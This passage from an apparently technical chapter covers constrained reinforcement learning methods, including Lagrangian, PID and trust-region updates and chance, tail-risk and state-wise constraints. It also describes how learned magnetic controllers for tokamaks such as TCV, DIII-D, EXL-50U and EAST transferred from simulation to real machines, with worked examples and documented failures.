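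The main advantage of a cost limit is that it means the same thing when the reward changes. Achiam and colleagues showed how sensitive the alternative, a fixed penalty, can be to its coefficient. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but assigned a cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty coefficient of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

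### Letting the algorithm set the price

The most common way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns it back into a penalty problem but adjusts the penalty during training. It uses the combined objective

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is never negative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". Each round of training has three steps:

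1. Run the current policy in the simulator and estimate J_C.
2. Change the policy slightly in the direction that increases J − λJ_C.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

The penalty weight λ rises while the policy's expected cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. If training settles with λ above zero, the expected cost must equal d, so designers don't need to work out the right weight in advance.

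The penalty weight λ adjusts late, however, because it is a running total of past violations. A toy model shows this delay. Let c be the number of contacts per 1,000 discharges, with a limit of 10. Each policy step adds 2.5(4 − λ) to c, which cannot fall below zero, so c holds steady when λ = 4. Training starts at c = 30 and λ = 0, with η = 0.1. The last two columns of the table add a correction explained below it.

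| Round | Contacts, ordinary update | λ | Contacts, with proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 6.3 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 8.9 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 24.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 20.1 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

With the ordinary update, the cost comes back within budget in round 5, but by then λ is more than twice as large as it needs to be. The policy overcorrects, λ takes until round 12 to fall below 4, and the cost climbs again. The cost keeps swinging between about 0 and 20.

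Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar fault in control engineering. The ordinary update is the integral term of a PID loop, with J_C − d as the error. They added the other two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·R).

I is the running total of J_C − d, floored at zero, and R is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term reacts to a violation at once. The derivative term raises the Lagrange multiplier as the cost climbs towards the budget, before any violation. The corrected columns in the table use K_P = 0.3, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.

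They tested the idea in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards targets among hazards. With the ordinary update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. The proportional term damped most of the oscillation and overshoot. A much larger η also removed the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

Damping helps less when training can choose only between two very different policies. In the wall example from the previous section, the risky policy hit the wall in 63% of one-second discharges, and a penalty of about 420 was enough to make the safe policy preferable. With d = 0.01 and the ordinary update, one round with the risky policy raises λ by 0.62η, while one round with the safe policy lowers it by 0.01η. Near λ = 420, training would run about 62 safe rounds for each risky one. The average cost over training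 is on budget, but neither policy has a contact rate near 1%. Contacts in a simulator do no damage, but a designer who stops training at the wrong round gets the risky policy.

Rare events also make J_C hard to estimate. A policy whose contact rate is exactly the 1% budget produces no contact in 37% of batches of 100 discharges, and a policy at twice the budget produces none in 13%. λ falls after each batch without contact. Larger batches would help, but even 100 one-second discharges would take about 500 hours of computing on the TCV simulator.

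Proofs that the Lagrangian method reaches an optimal policy within the limit on expected cost usually assume that the multiplier λ changes more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore produce many policies that exceed the limit before λ grows large enough to prevent it, and the proofs cover only the policy at convergence.

### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimisation, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy during training within the budget. It predicts the cost of a new policy from data collected with the old one, which works only if the two behave similarly. The algorithm therefore restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most δ on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Within that region, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted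 cost is at most d. It also recomputes the multiplier at each update instead of keeping a running total, which could lag behind.

The prediction can still be wrong. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·g·ε/(1 − g)²,

where g is the discount factor. The quantity ε measures how much the new policy's choice of action can change the expected future cost, in the state where it changes it most. With g = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If ε is just 0.001, the bound allows an excess of 1.4, which is no restriction at all when the cost is a probability of contact. Holding the excess to 0.01 would require ε below about 0.000007. A different version of the update guarantees no excess, provided that the first policy is within budget, but its steps are too small to be practical.

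The working algorithm adds further approximations. If an update leaves the policy exceeding the cost limit by too much, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also built in a margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost, which also gives the algorithm a signal before any violation occurs.

In simulations, the algorithm brought costs almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. In the circle task, the Lagrangian policy stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, after about 350 iterations. The cost then rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust.

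### How often trained policies exceed the budget

Later comparisons are less favourable to constrained policy optimisation. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 methods on nine simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Five tasks limited a robot's speed and four required it to avoid hazards. Each method was trained with five random seeds and a budget of 25 cost units per episode. The table shows the number of tasks in which each method's average cost over the last 100 rounds of training was above 25, and its cost on one of the harder tasks, in which a simulated car must press buttons.

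| Method | Tasks over budget, of 9 | Cost on the car-and-buttons task |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 4 | 25.8 |
| PID Lagrangian | 4 | 32.7 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | at least 4 | 33.3 |
| IPO (penalty that grows near the budget) | 8 | 34.7 |
| EPO (adaptive penalty) | 1 | 24.2 |
| CSPO | 0 | 23.4 |

Some of these excesses are too small to matter. For example, the Lagrangian method's result of 25.8 has an uncertainty of 2.2. Other excesses are around 30% of the budget.

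CSPO, the new method of Belouadah and colleagues, adds a correction to the policy update only when the policy exceeds its cost limit. The correction grows with the violation, much like a proportional term, and is also scaled to how sharply the cost responds to changes in the policy. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's developers, who used different settings for the speed and hazard tasks. They warn that the method needs accurate estimates of how the cost responds, which are harder to get when violations are rare.

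Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured violations during training. In a task where a simulated car pushes an object, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, violated its constraint for 68% of training with an ordinary multiplier and 62% with a PID multiplier. Their method reduced this to 42%. It estimates and cancels the disturbance that drives the cost away from its target, and it tightens the budget gradually at the start.

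They also tested final policies on a swimming robot. Policies trained with PPO and a PID multiplier had an average cost of 22.4 but still violated the constraint 28% of the time. The new method halved the violation rate to 14%. Zhang and colleagues found PID multipliers sensitive to their settings and hard to transfer between tasks, whereas Stooke and colleagues had found them easier to tune than the ordinary update. Both may be right, since the ordinary update is itself hard to tune.

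### Stricter limits

A limit on average cost is unsuitable for irreversible damage, even when it is well enforced, because ninety-nine clean discharges would not compensate for one that wrecked the machine. Setting the budget d to zero does not solve this, because it breaks the Lagrangian method. Costs are never negative, so J_C − d can no longer fall below zero, and λ can never decrease. The theory behind CSPO, for example, assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

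Researchers have therefore developed constraints on other properties of the cost. Take three policies that overload a coil for an average of 1 ms per discharge:

| Policy | Average overload | Discharges above 5 ms | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 ms in every discharge | 1 ms | 0% | 1 ms |
| B: 50 ms in 2% of discharges | 1 ms | 2% | 50 ms |
| C: 1,000 ms in 0.1% of discharges | 1 ms | 0.1% | 100 ms |

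All three satisfy an expected-cost budget of 1 ms. A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a bad outcome. If at most 1% of discharges may exceed 5 ms, B violates the constraint but C satisfies it, even though C has by far the worst single event. This is still an expected-cost constraint for the training algorithm, with a cost of 1 for each discharge above 5 ms.

Estimating that probability directly takes many samples. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead bounds it with Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and the variance. With a mean of 1 ms and a standard deviation of s, the chance of reaching 5 ms is at most s²/(s² + 16). For policy B the bound is 75%, but the true probability is 2%. A designer who relies on the bound will therefore reject many policies that meet the limit.

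A *tail-risk constraint* limits the average of the worst outcomes, called the conditional value at risk. *TRC* (2023) combines this measure with a trust region. Limiting the average over the worst 1% of outcomes to 10 ms rejects both B and C. The measure still averages within the tail, so C's one-second overload appears as 100 ms. For an all-or-nothing event such as wall contact, the measure gives no information beyond the probability of contact.

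A *state-wise constraint* applies at every moment of every discharge. If it forbids any overload, all three policies violate it. A single multiplier cannot easily represent a limit in every state, so *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network for the multiplier. But once a plasma has left the recoverable region, no penalty can keep it off the wall. The multiplier for a state outside that region cannot converge, so a state-wise method also needs to find the region's boundary.

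These constraints limit different things, but the training algorithm determines when each limit holds. With a multiplier, the limit holds at best for the converged policy. A trust region can also keep policies within a looser limit during training, which matters mainly when training takes place on the plant itself. In both cases the guarantee applies to the simulator and the range of conditions used in training. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, classes the constraints of a constrained Markov decision process as "soft".

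### Evidence from plants

The closest thing to a plant-wide test is a simulation study, *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026). It used a model of a papermaking line and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 controls. On the papermaking line, the paper's weight had to stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. The study scored each policy on how often it broke limits, how bad its worst cases were and how long it took to recover, under a mix of normal and stressed conditions.

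Constrained training cut the failure rate of deployed policies by more than half, from 29.4% with plain PPO to 14.2% with PPO plus a multiplier and 12.8% with constrained policy optimisation. Conventional PID control had a failure rate of 22.3%. A cautious form of model predictive control, which plans ahead using a model of the plant, had the lowest rate at 11.2%, but it covered 71% of cases, compared with about 90% for the constrained policies.

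*From Uncertain to Safe* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on a tokamak simulator. The controller had to make the plasma's pressure and current distribution follow changing targets while keeping the edge safety factor above 4.98 at every moment. The Constrained Decision Transformer broke this limit in 0.54% of time steps, which would have met a budget of 1% of time steps, but the violations occurred in 8% of the simulated runs. A controller that imitated recorded actions broke the limit in 1.34% of time steps, and these violations occurred in 42% of runs.

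Two methods with Lagrangian multipliers never broke the limit, but they barely controlled the plasma. Their tracking error was more than 90 times that of Hu and colleagues' method, which also never broke the limit and allows a margin for errors in its own predictions. The test combined the multipliers with supervised learning and model predictive control, so reinforcement learning with multipliers may not track as poorly.

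There is little hardware evidence for expected-cost budgets on physical plants. The learned magnetic controllers on TCV, DIII-D and EXL-50U relied on rewards and episode termination instead. For the Chinese tokamak HL-3, *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model* (2024) capped changes in coil voltage at 20 volts per millisecond and penalised commands that would make a coil current cross zero repeatedly. *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns with explicit limits on plasma density, safety factor and vertical growth rate, but it also enforced these limits through penalties in the reward.

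## From the simulator to the machine

Penalties, ended episodes and cost budgets all act on a simulated plant, so they protect the real one only if the two behave alike. The learned magnetic controllers for TCV, DIII-D, EXL-50U and the Chinese tokamak EAST were trained in simulation and then run on the machines without further training, which engineers call zero-shot transfer. They controlled real plasmas, often to within a centimetre or two, but one let the plasma move towards the wall and another drove a coil past its current limit.

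### How much physics the simulator needs

A plasma has so little mass that the forces on it balance almost instantly. A simulator for magnetic control can therefore treat the plasma as always in balance and calculate only how the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma change over time. The TCV simulator does this, recalculating the full shape of the plasma at every step but leaving out the flow of heat through it. Instead, it describes the interior with two adjustable numbers, the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure and the safety factor at the centre, which sets how strongly the current concentrates there.

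Subbotin and colleagues used a simulator for DIII-D that also calculates heat transport from the centre of the plasma to its edge. Guo and colleagues modelled the plasma in EXL-50U as a ring of current that can move but cannot change shape. This was the simplest model and by far the quickest to train on.

| Machine | Plasma model | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| TCV | Changing shape, simplified interior | 1–3 days with 5,000 simulations in parallel |
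| DIII-D | Changing shape and heat transport | Under 24 hours on 512 processor threads |
| EXL-50U | Rigid ring | 30–40 minutes on one graphics card |

Xing and colleagues, who also used a rigid model, write it as a single circuit equation:

M* dI/dt + R I = V.

Here I is the list of currents in the coils, vessel and plasma, V the applied voltages, R the resistances, and M* the inductances after a correction for the plasma's movement. That correction determines the vertical growth rate. If the vessel were a single circuit with inductance L and resistance R, and the moving plasma subtracted an amount X from the inductance, the growth rate of an unstable plasma would be

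γ = R/(X − L).

With X = 1.25L, γ is 4R/L. If X is really 1.20L, which is 4% less, γ is 5R/L, or 25% more. A small error in the plasma's response can therefore cause a large error in the growth rate, and the size of the recoverable region depends on that rate.

Guo and colleagues checked their model by feeding it the coil voltages from a real discharge. The simulated plasma current and radial position followed the measurements closely, but the vertical position did not. They attribute this to a simplified model of the fast vertical control. Xing and colleagues ran a stricter check with the PID controller in the loop, updating the model every 10 ms from the recorded discharge. In the more unstable of two discharges, the simulated plasma made large excursions or escaped control, while the real one only oscillated. To match the real behaviour, they added noise and multiplied the simulated position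 reading by 2.3 in that discharge and by 2.6 in the other. Because they chose these large corrections separately for each discharge, the match is weak evidence that the model would predict a new one well.

### Delays, noise and power supplies

A policy trained with instant, exact commands may react too strongly on a machine where commands take effect late. The TCV team therefore measured how the sensors and power supplies behaved and added this behaviour to the simulator. They represented the sensor electronics by a delay and random noise, and each power supply by a fixed delay, a fixed voltage error and a further error that changed between episodes. The real supplies are more complicated, but this approximation was good enough for control.

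On DIII-D, devices called choppers set the coil voltages. The voltage depends nonlinearly on the policy's command, the coil current and the supply voltage, so Subbotin and colleagues included an existing model of the choppers in the simulator. The wiring between supplies and coils can also change from one discharge to the next, and each policy works for only one wiring arrangement. If an operator loaded the wrong policy, its commands would reach the wrong coils or drive current in the wrong direction.

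Guo and colleagues used a simpler correction for EXL-50U, in which the actual voltage is a constant multiple of the command plus a constant offset. They then tested the finished policy in simulation with a 2 ms delay and 2 cm of position noise, and it kept the plasma within safe limits, with moderate vertical oscillations. Xing and colleagues used noise that carries over from step to step, with each value keeping about 76–80% of the previous one. This is a harder test than independent noise of the same size, because errors persist in the same direction long enough to move the plasma.

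Delay is a particular problem on EAST, which has a double-walled vessel and superconducting coils. Wang and Wang state in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux Scheme on Superconductor Tokamak* that a change in the external field takes more than 20 ms to penetrate fully into the plasma. Their policy issues a command every millisecond, so many of its recent commands have not yet had their full effect. A policy that received only the latest measurements could not account for these delayed effects and might keep correcting an error that earlier commands were already going to remove. Wang and Wang therefore gave the policy the current value and the 20 previous values of each of 11 quantities, for a total of 231 inputs.

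### Domain randomisation

Even a good simulator needs values for properties that nobody can measure directly during a discharge, such as the plasma's electrical resistance. In domain randomisation, the training program draws these values at random from a chosen range, so that the policy has to work for all of them. If ξ stands for the values and J(π, ξ) for the total reward policy π earns under them, training maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over that range.

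The TCV team varied the plasma's resistance, its pressure and the concentration of its current. They took the ranges from past experiments, drew new values for each training episode and did not include them in the policy's inputs. A policy that received the values could learn a separate response to each, but it would also need them on the real machine.

For DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues varied the starting temperature at the centre of the plasma from 1,000 to 5,000 electronvolts (roughly 12 to 58 million degrees), along with the edge temperature, the impurity content and the initial coil currents. A shorter account of the same experiments, *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues), describes the temperature and impurity ranges as wider than the machine's usual operating range.

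A wider range protects against more errors in the simulator, but it makes control less precise. The simple model of vertical motion from earlier shows why. Suppose that a controller responds to the measured height with gain K, and that the measurement contains random noise n:

dz/dt = γz − K(z + n).

The plasma is stable only if K is greater than γ, but a higher gain passes more noise to the coils. For rapid, uncorrelated noise, the variance of the height is proportional to K²/(K − γ), which is smallest when K = 2γ. The table gives the size of the vertical jitter, relative to the best possible value at a growth rate of 400 per second, when a designer chooses this gain for the highest growth rate in the training range.

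| Highest growth rate in training | Gain K (per second) | Jitter if γ = 400 | Jitter if γ = 800 | Jitter if γ = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 800 | 1.00 | control lost | control lost |
| 800 | 1,600 | 1.15 | 1.41 | control lost |
| 1,600 | 3,200 | 1.51 | 1.63 | 2.00 |

If the real growth rate is 400 per second, designing for 1,600 increases the jitter by about half. Delay makes the trade-off worse because it also sets a maximum gain. With a delay of 1 ms, any gain above about 1,330 makes the 400-per-second plasma's oscillations grow, so both more cautious designs would lose control of a plasma that the first design could hold. A neural network can respond more flexibly than a single gain, but it has the same trade-off if its inputs do not show which plasma it is controlling.

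### A critic with more information

Randomisation makes learning harder, because the same action can have different results for reasons that the policy cannot observe. An asymmetric actor-critic reduces this problem by giving the critic abilities or information that the actor lacks. These add no requirements on the machine, where only the actor runs.

On TCV the actor had no memory. The critic was almost three times as large and had a memory of earlier steps, from which it could infer hidden properties of the plasma and the effect of delays. Policies trained with a critic built like the actor performed notably worse. They still performed worse when that critic was enlarged to 3.4 million parameters, nearly five times the size of the one with memory.

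Subbotin and colleagues gave their DIII-D critic noise-free measurements from the simulator, along with the exact plasma boundary, the positions of the centre and X-points, and how fast all of these were changing. The actor received only noisy readings from magnetic sensors and coils. It trained about twice as fast and reached a higher final reward than with a critic limited to the actor's inputs. The extra information helps the critic train the actor, but it cannot help the actor distinguish two plasmas that produce the same sensor readings.

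### Removing steady errors

A policy without memory responds in the same way every time it receives the same inputs, and this can leave a constant error. Suppose that a small unmodelled force pushes the plasma upward at a speed w. In the equation above, without noise, the plasma settles at a height of

z = w/(K − γ).

With K = 800, γ = 400 and w = 2 metres per second, the plasma stays 5 mm too high indefinitely. The integral term of a PID loop removes such an offset.

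The first TCV policies had noticeable steady errors in plasma current. To reduce them, Tracey and colleagues added the average current error since the policy took over to the policy's inputs. In simulation this greatly reduced the steady error, though the shape error rose slightly. They avoided giving the policy its own memory because a policy with memory might adapt too closely to the simulator. An average is weaker than a true integral because it gradually shrinks once the error reaches zero, while an integral stays constant and can maintain the correction.

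Xing and colleagues tested integral compensation on vertical control in simulation. They compared PID, their learned policy and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), whose gains balance squared error against squared voltage in a linear model. They designed the LQR and trained the policy on a model of one EXL-50U discharge, then tested all the controllers on a model of another discharge. The target height rose to 5 cm, stayed there and returned to zero, all within 250 ms.

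| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 36 V |
| LQR | never | 96.1 | 38 V |
| LQR with integral | 79 ms | 9.2 | 37 V |
| Learned policy | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24 V |
| Learned policy with integral | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30 V |

The learned policy settled quickly and used the least voltage, but without the integral term its accumulated error was twice that of PID. The LQR depended on the integral term even more. PID has an integral term by design, so it is fairest to compare it with the learned policy in the last row, which had less than half PID's error and still used less voltage.

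### Accuracy on TCV

In the first TCV experiments, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the learned policy. The team aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and the boundary within 2 cm. The table gives root-mean-square errors for five discharges.

| Plasma | Current error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of changes in current, height and shape | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
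| Very tall plasma (elongation 1.9) | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape with additional heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| "Negative triangularity" (a D shape facing backwards) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

All five met the team's aims. The team calculated the boundary after each discharge with a method accurate to about 1 cm, so the smallest errors in the table are close to the measurement limit. The team also ran one policy in two discharges and found similar behaviour until they switched on additional heating in the second.

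The tall plasma was the hardest to stabilise. Its vertical growth rate exceeded 1,400 per second, so a displacement doubled in less than half a millisecond, or five control cycles. By the rule of thumb from Wai and colleagues, the delay should have been below about 0.024 ms, but one control cycle on TCV takes 0.1 ms. The policy still succeeded, with a much smaller margin than engineers would normally want. The same plasma may not be controllable on a machine with slower equipment. By the earlier formula, at this growth rate a delay of 0.1 ms reduces the recoverable distance by 13%, and a delay of 1 ms reduces it by 75%.

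Later tests on TCV showed that better results in simulation do not always carry over to the machine. Tracey and colleagues compared how well three policies held a simple plasma steady, with one real discharge for each.

| Policy | Boundary error in simulation | Boundary error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training and strict reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

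With the strict reward, the error was half as large in simulation but larger on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the training range and that the third policy was less robust to this. The error started small and grew during the discharge, which fits their explanation because a wrong resistance gradually drives the coil currents away from their expected values. But each policy had only one discharge, so chance differences between plasmas could also explain the larger error. In the snowflake discharge described earlier, the X-point error was 1.7 cm, more than six times the simulated error of 0.27 cm.

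A learning algorithm can also exploit a simulator's errors, because it rewards any behaviour that scores well, even if it works only in simulation. This was a risk when Tracey and colleagues sped up training by dividing a long discharge into parts and starting some simulations partway through. They calculated each part's starting coil currents separately, so these did not necessarily match the currents at the end of the previous part. A policy could have learned to push the coils towards their limits late in one part, since the currents would be reset at the start of the next. To prevent this, they ran usually between a quarter and a half of the simulations over the full discharge. With three parts, training reached a score of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours instead of 40, and a test on TCV showed no sign of the problem.

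### The DIII-D plasma that moved towards the wall

Subbotin and colleagues first tried their controller on DIII-D for half a second in shot 201381, with the machine's fast vertical control still running. In the next discharge, shot 201382, they ran it for three seconds, although its training episodes had lasted only one. The plasma was in H-mode, a state in which it retains heat unusually well, and received more heating than the discharge used as the reference for training. One second after the controller took over, the fast vertical control switched off as planned, and the controller kept the plasma stable on its own until the discharge ended.

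This was the discharge mentioned earlier, in which the centre of the plasma stayed on target but the outer boundary moved significantly closer to the wall. The extra heating had raised the plasma's pressure, and the policy had set the total current in the shaping coils about 15% lower. Together these changes made the plasma expand outward. An operator monitoring only the centre's position would not have noticed the problem.

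The likely cause is how the simulator treated pressure. To save computing time, Subbotin and colleagues had left out the additional heating and imitated hot plasmas by starting some episodes at a high temperature. Without the additional heating, these plasmas cooled during the episode, so the policy trained on plasmas with falling pressure but never on one that stayed hot for seconds. Tests at different heating powers fit this explanation. With little heating, the errors in shape and centre position stayed below 2 cm, and they grew as the pressure rose.

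For the next round of policies, Subbotin and colleagues took temperature and density profiles measured in real discharges, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4 and held them constant throughout each episode. This let the policies train on plasmas with steady high pressure. On the machine, they kept the overall shape error within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm. Neither changes in heating power nor frozen fuel pellets fired into the plasma visibly affected the centre's position.

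The change in how pressure was treated probably explains much of the improvement, but the training set also grew. The policy in shot 201382 had trained on 119 starting plasmas from five discharges, while the new policies trained on 2,230 from 14. Across 11 discharges with the same target shape, the vertical position of the X-point was still typically off by as much as 4 cm. That position depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training had not controlled.

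### Vertical control on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues published the first results for their vertical controller on EXL-50U in August 2026. In more than ten discharges, the learned policy took over from PID for a set period and kept the plasma stable throughout. For seven of these discharges, they compared the last 100 ms under PID with the first 100 ms under the policy. The average position error was typically 1–5 mm with either controller, but the policy used less voltage in all seven.

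PID always ran first, so the policy took over a plasma that PID had already settled, and both controllers worked in fairly steady conditions. The comparison shows that the policy can maintain good control with less effort, but it gives little information about how either controller would recover from a large disturbance. The LQR also ran on the machine, and in the one discharge shown it kept the vertical position to a standard deviation of 6 mm over 600 ms. Xing and colleagues do not rank it against the others because the plasma current and test length differed.

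Shot 20177, in which the policy had control from 550 to 750 ms, showed its limits. For the first 100 ms, the plasma stayed close to its target height. Then the plasma current began to fall as the discharge moved towards shutdown, and the plasma drifted from the target with growing oscillations. The seven-discharge comparison includes only the first 100 ms of the policy's control in this shot. Xing and colleagues attribute the poorer control to the mismatch between the changing plasma and the model used in training. They conclude that integral compensation is not enough for this phase and suggest using more robust designs or updating the model as the plasma changes.

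Guo and colleagues tested their policy for plasma current and radial position in more than ten discharges on the same machine, leaving fast vertical control to a PID loop. In the longest run they describe, the policy controlled a limited plasma for 650 ms. The average radial error was 5 mm, compared with 16 mm in a similar discharge under PID. They report the reduction in mean squared radial error as 41% in the text but 83% in a table, and the 83% agrees better with their other figures. The average error in plasma current was about 6 kA for both controllers, but the largest error was 32 kA with the policy and 19 kA with PID.

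The same policy could not fully sustain diverted plasmas. Its simulator treated the plasma as rigid and contained no X-point. Randomisation could not have prepared the policy for one, because it covers uncertainty about the values in a model and does not add missing physics.

### A coil limit on EAST

On EAST, Wang and Wang let a PID controller run the first three seconds of shot 152246 and then switched to their learned policy. The policy quickly reduced the large errors present at the switch. After 2.06 seconds, the current in one of the shaping coils passed 12.5 kA, and the machine's protection system ended the discharge.

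The design of the training makes this failure understandable. The policy received errors in plasma current, boundary and X-point, but it did not receive the coil currents. Its reward penalised abrupt changes in voltage, not high current. Superconducting coils make this omission more serious. In an ordinary coil, a constant voltage V leads to a steady current of V/R. A superconducting coil has almost no resistance, so its current keeps rising:

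I(t) = I₀ + Vt/L.

Even a small, steady voltage command can therefore take the coil past its limit. The training episodes also simulated only two seconds of control, so a current that rose too slowly to cause trouble within that time would never have affected the training. On EAST, the policy ran for almost exactly two seconds before the coil reached its limit.

Wang and Wang responded by changing the policy's inputs. They doubled the scaling factor for the X-point error and passed that error through a high-pass filter with a time constant of 0.7 seconds. The filter lets rapid changes through but gradually removes constant errors, leaving about 6% after two seconds. A later discharge, shot 152727, lasted significantly longer.

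The filter probably helped because it stopped the policy from pushing the coils harder and harder against an error it could not remove. Unlike integral compensation, the filter lets a steady error persist. The policy still receives no information about the coil currents, so a different disturbance could push a coil past its limit in the same way. Adding the coil currents to the inputs and the reward would address the cause more directly.

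### Deliberate model errors

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) studies how well a policy performs when its simulator is wrong. The study simulates a plasma the size of ITER's and includes no hardware test. The policy adjusts the plasma current, heating power and elongation to control the heat energy stored in the plasma and the edge safety factor. It acts every half second, so it deals with much slower changes than the magnetic controllers above.

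The policy does not command voltages. It changes three setpoints, which are target values that other controllers on a real machine would have to carry out. Each setpoint has a fixed range and a maximum change per step:

| Setpoint | Range | Maximum change per 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | 10–16 million amperes (MA) | 0.05 MA |
| Heating power | 0–100 megawatts | 5 megawatts |
| Elongation | 1.65–2.00 | 0.01 |

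Like the voltage range of the EXL-50U policies, these limits hold regardless of what the policy has learned, but they apply only to what it requests. In the simulation, the actual plasma current deviates from the requested value by up to 3.4%, so a request for 16 MA could produce about 16.5 MA. A designer would therefore have to set the request limit somewhat below the machine's true limit.

Those deviations are among the deliberate errors. Every two seconds, the simulator made small random changes to the actual current, heating and elongation, and to plasma properties such as heat loss and impurity content. The changes accumulated within fixed bounds. Because the values changed during an episode instead of staying constant, the policy had to keep adjusting.

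Choi and colleagues then tested the policy on 100 pairs of targets. It brought both quantities within 5% of their targets in 85 cases. In nine of the 15 failures, plasma current and heating power were both at their upper limits, so the policy could not raise either further to get closer to the targets.

In another test, they added a constant error to the measurement of stored energy. The policy adjusted the plasma until the false reading was back near its target of 270 megajoules (MJ), which shows that it responds to measurements and has not just memorised a setting for each target. It also means that a faulty sensor can make the policy overshoot. When the sensor read 50 MJ too low, the policy raised the true energy to about 318 MJ, 18% above the target. Randomising the plasma does not protect against a wrong sensor, and any safety device that relied on the same sensor would miss the excess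 too.

Finally, Choi and colleagues replaced the simulator's model of heat transport with each of two others and changed the plasma's density, its edge conditions and the share of heating power it absorbs. Without retraining, the policy's typical error was 5.3% with the first replacement model and 4.3% with the second, compared with 3.2% in the original simulator. With the first model, the policy performed about as well on targets outside the training range as on those inside it, but with the second it performed somewhat worse outside the range.

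These results are encouraging for a policy facing several unfamiliar conditions at once, but they all come from a single training run. Choi and colleagues did not train a second policy without the deliberate errors for comparison, so the resilience may come from the randomisation, or simply from feedback, since any feedback controller corrects some of its model's errors. The simulation also left out actuator response times and measurement noise, two of the things the TCV team had to model before their policy worked on hardware.

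### Outside the training range

A policy can keep working after conditions leave its training range. One of the first DIII-D policies was trained on a plasma with only brief bursts of 2 megawatts of heating, yet it kept control of an H-mode plasma with a continuous 7.5 megawatts. Its errors were larger until the heating stopped, then disappeared.

Tracey and colleagues measured the decline more systematically in simulation by giving a trained policy targets lower in the vessel than those it was trained on. Lowering the targets by 2 cm increased the average boundary error only from 0.67 to 0.78 cm. At 10 cm the error was 3.4 cm, and at 20 cm the policy could no longer form a diverted plasma. A successful test slightly outside the training range therefore does not justify going much further.

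Subbotin and colleagues suggest using the training range as a formal boundary for power plants, which will run in only a few conditions. The policy would operate with known accuracy inside that range, and leaving it would count as a fault and trigger the machine's protection. This requires real-time measurements of the quantities that define the range. Plasma current is easy to measure, so a simple check could have detected that shot 20177 was leaving the conditions in which the policy worked well. The plasma's resistance, which may have caused the larger error on TCV, has to be estimated from other measurements, and that estimate would need to be reliable enough to justify stopping a discharge.

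## Learning from plant records and from trials on the plant

A physics simulator contains only the physics its designers put into it. The one for EXL-50U did not include an X-point, and the first one for DIII-D did not include a plasma that stayed hot. For some quantities, such as the rotation speeds of different plasma layers, no simulator is accurate enough to train on. Designers can instead train the controller on records of the plant's past operation or run cautious trials on the plant itself.

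### Training on a fixed set of records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on recorded transitions. Each transition contains the plant's state s, the action a that somebody or something took, the reward r and the next state s′. Many algorithms use these to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s. They move each estimate towards

r + g·max Q(s′, a′),

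where g is the discount factor and the maximum covers every possible next action a′.

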